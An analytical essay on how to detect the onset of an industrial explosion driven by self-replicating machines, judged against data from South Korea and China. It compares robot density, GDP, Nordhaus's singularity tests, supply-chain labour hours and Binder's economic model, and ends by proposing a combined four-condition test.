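The hours that people spend on each new machine would be a good warning sign of an industrial explosion, but nobody publishes them. Robot density is published every year but is a poor indicator. A useful indicator has to show no explosion in South Korea and China so far, because neither country's machines have begun to multiply on their own, and it has to show one if machines anywhere start multiplying without added labour. Most of the figures in news reports about robots would wrongly show an explosion in South Korea and China.

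### Figures that give false alarms

Robot density fails both requirements. South Korea's density set records while its economic growth slowed, and China's fell by almost two thirds when statisticians changed how they counted its workers. Density would also miss a real onset, because in the earlier model of a town with 1,000 workers, it stays the same when software takes over all the machines.

Growth in robot installations has already been a false alarm twice in China. It reached about 60% in both 2017 and 2021, and each boom ended within a year. The latest increase, 20% in 2025, is smaller than either. The data are fairly good, but they measure how many robots factories bought, not how much human work went into making those robots.

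Fast growth from a small base is even easier to misread. World output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, and Denain and Rivière calculate that continuing this trend would bring it to about 75 million a year by 2031. They consider this projection far more speculative than the same projection for drones or four-legged robots. Growth in robotic lawn mowers has exceeded 300% a year, but people don't see this as the start of an industrial explosion. American synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War because the government wanted rubber, and people built and ran the plants.

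GDP growth can be high without an onset and modest during one. Catch-up growth took South Korea and China to 9% or 10% a year when they had few robots. An investment boom can also raise growth without an onset. A Federal Reserve roadmap (2026) tries to separate American growth due only to AI investment from AI's wider effects on jobs and productivity, and finds limited signs of the wider effects so far. South Korea's 2026 upturn comes largely from selling chips for that investment.

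The opposite error could happen if prices collapse. Suppose an economy makes 100 machines and 100 haircuts a year, each costing $100. Later it makes 1,000 machines at $5 each and still provides 100 haircuts at $100. Valued at the old prices, output has risen from $20,000 to $110,000, or 5.5-fold. Valued at the new prices, it has risen from $10,500 to $15,000, or by 43%. Both figures are valid, and statisticians' methods give something in between. Counting physical output avoids the problem, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes physical output as easier to measure than GDP, partly because AI may create many new products that have no earlier price to compare with.

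The von Neumann growth rate measures how fast an automated economy could grow, but it is a poor indicator of a real onset. The calculation assumes that machines already do all the work, so it gives a high rate whether or not they do. In a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that older American tables give even faster rates than those for 2017, although factories needed more human work in those years.

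### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The best-known tests come from William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which growth rises rapidly because computers and AI keep improving themselves and everything else. He sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers, software and similar equipment. Growth of output is

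g = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. If capital can easily replace labour, α rises towards 1 as capital becomes cheap and plentiful. Growth then depends less and less on the number of workers. In one simulation the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Almost nothing dramatic happens for decades, but after about 70 years growth takes off. It passes 20% a year at around the time capital's share passes 80%.

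Nordhaus derived six tests for an approaching singularity from this model. Two were positive on American data up to about 2015. Capital's share of income had been rising by roughly half a percentage point a year since 2000, but at that pace it would not reach 80% until 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated the exercise for the United States. It keeps three of the six tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The table shows the original six, with the lab's ratings for July 2026.

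| Nordhaus's test | Result with data to about 2015 | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
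| Official figures miss a growing part of productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now, no regular data |

Among the added indicators, real interest rates and electricity generation give mild evidence of a transformation. Output growth, total energy use and two measures of capital's share through the supply chain are neutral. Altogether, the lab counts two strong signals, four mild and six neutral, and sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

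To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates thousands of paths it could have taken since by chance. A reading above 80% of those paths counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. If nothing had changed, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should fall in one of those categories by chance, but six do. However, the lab centres the simulated paths on each indicator's level in 2010 so that a long, steady trend counts as evidence. Both strong signals continue such trends, so they are as compatible with another few decades like the last few as they are with an onset.

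The ratings can also change for small reasons. An earlier edition from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates neutral and gave the same written explanation that now accompanies a rating of mild.

The lab was right to drop the test of whether capital grows faster than output. Nordhaus expected that it would, as information capital accumulated. The lab argues that each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. The test would also wrongly signal an onset in South Korea and China, where the investment needed for each extra unit of yearly output has risen steeply. Such a rise usually happens because there are too few workers for the added machines, which is the opposite of what an onset would involve.

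A rising capital share is more useful but easy to misread. The share did not rise noticeably in South Korea or China during the 2010s, but higher memory-chip prices could push it up in South Korea. In a preliminary draft of *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) warn that a few leading AI firms can dominate the American figures, which then show little about whether machines are replacing labour elsewhere.

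### Human hours through the whole supply chain

The most direct indicator is the number of hours people work to produce one more machine, including the hours at every supplier. The mines and machine shops from the earlier example show how to calculate it. Suppose the shops use 5 hours of work to make $1,000 of machines, and the mines use 10 hours to produce $1,000 of metal. Each $1,000 of machines contains $400 of metal. A tenth of all machines wears out each year, so some of the work goes into replacing them. If M is the total hours behind $1,000 of machines and N the total behind $1,000 of metal, then

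M = 5 + 0.4 × N + 0.1 × M

N = 10 + 0.2 × M

The solution for M is about 11 hours. If robots take over the machine shops entirely, the 5 becomes zero and M falls to 4.9. A visitor would see an empty factory, but 45% of the human work would still be there, in the mines. With many industries, the same calculation is

h = l × (I − A − D)⁻¹

where l lists the direct hours in each industry, A and D are the input-output tables for materials and for worn-out equipment, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.

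If the number of machines grew by 40% a year with no added labour, labour hours per machine would fall by 29% a year. Ordinary productivity growth of 3% a year lowers them by about 3%, so the difference would be visible even in rough data.

The data for measuring how much work goes into a robot are incomplete. Many countries publish input-output tables and hours worked by industry, and the OECD links the tables across borders. But the latest detailed US tables are for 2017, and no agency publishes the hours needed to produce a robot. The only available figure is a rough estimate that a $90,000 robot system takes about 2,100 hours of work.

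Stanford's network-adjusted capital share is the closest published substitute. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. At 100%, no one in the chain would receive wages, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as a full self-replication loop. The share for American electronics is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any American industry is also flat and below its peak from earlier this century.

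Because this measure uses dollars rather than hours, prices can distort it. Suppose a machine sells for $100, of which $60 pays wages somewhere in the chain and $40 goes to owners. If a shortage raises the price to $150 and wages stay the same, the capital share rises from 40% to 60%, even though people work as many hours as before. An onset would probably start with shortages of this kind, so the indicator might signal it at the right time, but partly because of higher prices rather than reduced labor. It would also falsely signal an onset during every chip boom.

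A simpler version compares growth in machinery output with growth in hours worked. If output grows quickly while total hours stay flat, producing more machines no longer requires more labour. The growth has to be fast, since slow growth with flat or falling hours is normal. American farms, for example, produce nearly three times as much as in the late 1940s with a small fraction of the labour, through ordinary automation spread over several generations.

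A slowdown in hiring can produce the same pattern for a few years. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output grew at nearly its earlier pace. Output per hour therefore rose faster. But capital growth also slowed, and one would expect it to speed up if machines were replacing workers. Firms may instead have been cutting hours they did not need after the pandemic.

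### Payback, returns, materials and doubling times

The payback time of an added robot is the cost of putting it to work divided by what it saves in a year. It was three years for the $90,000 system in the earlier example and six weeks for Binder's hypothetical general-purpose robot. No official statistics track it, so the best available evidence comes from sales brochures and surveys of buyers.

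A short payback period would be a useful early sign, but only if it is calculated from the cost of making the robot rather than its price. If a robot costs $30,000 to build and saves its owner $260,000 a year, its maker can charge far more than $30,000 while robots are scarce. At a price of $260,000, the buyer's payback period is a year, which is good but not extraordinary. The robot also needs equipment to work with. Adding the $420,000 of capital behind an average American factory job to the $30,000 build cost brings the total to $450,000. If that workplace produces $200,000 a year, payback takes more than two years.

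Returns on capital should hold up during an onset even as capital per worker rises, because the machines no longer need workers. Economists can estimate these returns every year from national accounts. But this indicator would have given a false signal in China, where returns stayed high until the mid-2000s despite enormous investment because millions of people were leaving farms to work with the new machines. Exports can also produce a false signal. South Korea invested about twelve won for each extra won of output in 2021–2025, but growth of 3.6% in 2026 lowers that to about eight, mainly because of chip exports.

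Electricity and metals figures are hard to fake because power stations and steelworks report physical quantities, often monthly. But ordinary industrialisation also needs a great deal of both. China's electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, and its steel output grew about fivefold. Both rose almost as much per worker, because the number of workers hardly changed. A test based only on these figures would have wrongly signalled an onset throughout the decade. In 2025, China's electricity use grew by about 5% and its steel output fell. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds a slight rise in the growth of US electricity generation, probably because of data centres.

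Doubling times that keep getting shorter would be stronger evidence. On an S-shaped curve they get longer, because the growth rate falls from the start, and under steady compounding they stay the same. They shorten if each round of machines also makes production more efficient, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a doubled industrial base to more than double its output. At present they are getting longer. China's robot stock was doubling every 3.6 years between 2019 and 2024, and its growth in 2025 implies a doubling time of 4.8 years. The drawback is that comparing three doublings means waiting until the quantity has grown eightfold.

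The table shows how ordinary causes could produce each of these signals.

| Indicator | Subsidies | Imports | Outsourcing | Shrinking workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours behind each machine | Pay for costly automation that firms would not otherwise buy | Foreign workers' hours go uncounted | Hours move to contractors | Firms drop their least productive work first |
| Machinery output up, hours flat | Pay for machines nobody ordered | Foreign parts raise the count of finished machines | Staff move to other industries in the statistics | Firms cannot hire, so hours stay flat |
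| Payback time | A 30% grant cuts three years to about two | Foreign makers sell below cost | Repair contracts leave out some costs | Higher wages raise the saving |
| Returns on capital | Raise profits | Cheap parts raise profits | Capital moves to suppliers' books | Lowers returns, so it could hide an onset |
| Electricity and metals per worker | Cheap power attracts smelters | Imported machines use power too | Labour-intensive work leaves, heavy industry stays | Fewer workers to divide by |
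| Shortening doubling times | Grow each year during a state campaign | Foreign suppliers supply the acceleration | Little effect | Little effect |

Renting can hide capital in a similar way. Bontadini and colleagues point out that when firms buy AI through the cloud, national accounts often record a purchase of services rather than the use of capital. The same would happen if a factory rented robots by the hour, because the robots would appear on their owner's books.

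### What a true onset should look like

Binder has modelled how the American economy would move from its present mix of industries to the one that grows fastest. The model divides the economy into 71 industries and starts from their actual capacity. It assumes that machines become able to do all human work on the first day, but that every industry keeps its present production methods. Each year, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new equipment, which is ready at once. The planner must keep consumption and net exports at today's levels and may reinvest everything else.

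The industries would grow at very different speeds. Machinery and basic metals would double within months, because they are now a small part of the economy and almost any increase in investment goes to them first. Construction would take somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, would grow slowest among the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. The table shows how many years utilities would take to reach each multiple of their present output.

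| | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour free, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing priced in, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing priced in, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In every case, the second doubling takes less than two thirds as long as the first. At emergency hours, for example, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. Doubling times shorten even without better technology, because the economy needs a few years to build the industries that build everything else. After that, growth settles at its fastest steady rate.

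Less generous assumptions delay this but don't change the order. If new capital takes four to six months on average to become useful, the first doubling at emergency hours takes about four years instead of 2.4. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Reusing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because most of this capital is in homes, shops and hospitals that people still need.

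The model's biggest assumption is that full automation arrives all at once. AI would probably take over different tasks in different years, and investors would take time to respond. The model's planner also has better information than any government or market. But companies would start building more machinery before automation was complete, which would shorten the first doubling.

Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machine tools and construction workers. Factory employment might also rise while the boom lasted. Indicators based on falling prices or factory layoffs would therefore miss the onset in its first few years, when a warning would be most useful.

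### A test that combines the best measures

No single indicator distinguishes a real onset from ordinary automation in both countries and all periods. Several together can be more reliable, because an ordinary cause that produces one signal often prevents another. In China in the 2000s, for example, workers leaving farms kept returns on capital high but also added to the hours worked.

The following test applies to a country's machine-making industries (machinery, electronics, metals, energy and factory construction) and all their suppliers. It can also apply to a regional cluster and its suppliers if the cluster produces at least 1% of the country's output. This minimum excludes products like humanoid robots that grow quickly from almost nothing. The test is met when four conditions hold for two years in a row.

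1. Output of machinery and output of basic metals each grow by at least 30% a year, measured in units or tonnes where possible.
2. Total hours worked do not rise, including those of contractors and foreign suppliers.
3. Each extra dollar of capital adds at least as much yearly output as before, although capital per hour worked is rising.
4. More than half of the new machines go back into these industries and their suppliers, which pay for them from their own sales rather than from subsidies.

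| | South Korea, 2010s | China, 2000s | China, 2025 | Modelled onset, first two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed | No, steel grew about 2% a year | No, steel grew about 17% a year | No, steel output fell | Yes, doubling within months |
| 2. Hours | Unclear, foreign hours unknown | No, industry added tens of millions of workers | Unclear, no figures for the whole chain | Yes, by assumption |
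| 3. Returns | No, falling | Yes, for most of the decade | No, falling | Yes, by assumption |
| 4. Self-supply | No, mostly cars and electronics | Unclear, much of the steel went into buildings | No, at most 22% of new robots | Yes, nearly all growth is reinvested |
| Alarm | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | On |

The fourth row uses robots as a stand-in for all machinery in South Korea and China in 2025, because figures for where other machines go are harder to find. The 22% is the share of China's new robots that went to the whole metal and machinery industry, so the share that helped make more machines must be lower.

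The last column is weak evidence that the test works. The model assumes that machines need no workers, so it could hardly fail the second condition. If people did crowd into factories at the start of a boom, as Binder thinks plausible, total hours would rise and the test would not detect the onset until machines had replaced them. One could relax the condition to let hours grow up to a fifth as fast as output. But China would then have met this condition as well as the third, because its steel output grew by about 17% a year in the 2000s while employment in industry and construction grew by only about 3%.

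The speed condition's threshold of 30% a year prevents false alarms that a 15% threshold would allow. China's steel output grew by almost a fifth in both 2001 and 2002, while employment in industry and construction fell slightly because state firms were laying off workers they had never needed. Those two years would have met a 15% threshold, at least for steel, and probably the second condition too. Even in its fastest two years, later in the decade, Chinese steel output grew by less than 30% a year. Machinery in Binder's model doubles within months, so if the model is right, the higher threshold would barely delay detection. It would miss a slower onset in which the number of machines grew by 20% a year without added labour.

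The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because governments can subsidise a firm through cheap loans, land and electricity that don't all appear in one budget. It is still worth keeping because, without it, a wartime programme that automated its arms factories could meet the other three conditions even if every new machine went into making aircraft.

### How late the alarm would come

An indicator that needs two years of data would signal an onset about three years after it began, because statisticians need about another year to collect and correct the data. At emergency hours and without construction delays, electricity output would already have doubled by then. With realistic delays, it would be a year or so from doubling. The indicator would give people a little warning before the fastest growth.

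Official figures for hours worked across the whole supply chain would come much later. The American tables are now nine years old. In Binder's three basic scenarios, which leave out construction delays, electricity output grows eightfold in less than eight years. A usable test would need a faster source, such as a yearly survey of hours at a few dozen robot makers, gearbox makers, steelworks and integrators.

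A small start would leave more time, if anyone noticed it. Suppose a few companies build an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and the rest of the economy adds a fraction f of its output every year. If the sector's continuous growth rate is g and an economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + g × k ÷ f) ÷ g

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, this takes 4.5 years if f is 13%, about what the United States now invests in physical capital. If f is only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. The table uses the second case and assumes that the rest of the economy does not grow.

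| Year | Automated sector's output, compared with the rest | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 7% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
| 12 | 74% | 24% |

In the eighth year the automated sector adds 2.9 percentage points to growth, about the size of South Korea's upturn in 2026, so anyone who followed only GDP could mistake it for a chip boom. Four and a half years later the economy has doubled. The combined test could be met around the sixth year, because the sector passes 1% of output in the fifth and statisticians need a year to report it. A test with no minimum size could be met in the third year, but the sector would then be as small as many fashionable industries that later stopped growing.

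Statistical noise causes a similar delay in detecting changes in national productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses a model that sorts American history into periods of high and low productivity growth, such as the fast late 1990s and the slow 2010s. If annualized quarterly growth typically differs from its average by three percentage points, detecting a lasting rise of 1.5 points with reasonable confidence takes about (2 × 3 ÷ 1.5)² = 16 quarters, or four years. A jump to 30% would be clear within one quarter, but it would be obvious without a statistical test.

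A looser test gives earlier warning but makes each alarm less likely to be real. Suppose an onset has a 1% chance of starting in any year, and the test catches 90% of onsets. If the test also gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years, only about 15% of its alarms are real. If false alarms fall to one ordinary year in 200, about 65% are real. These figures are invented for illustration. People who expect general-purpose robots within a few years would assume a higher yearly chance of onset and should accept more false alarms.

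How strict the test should be depends on what an alarm leads to. If it only prompts officials to visit factories and count the people working there, a false alarm does little harm, and the test could use a 15% threshold and a cluster of any size. If it leads to export controls or emergency laws, all four conditions should hold first. Factory visits would also show how many hours people work for each machine the plant produces, which is the hardest figure to get from published statistics.
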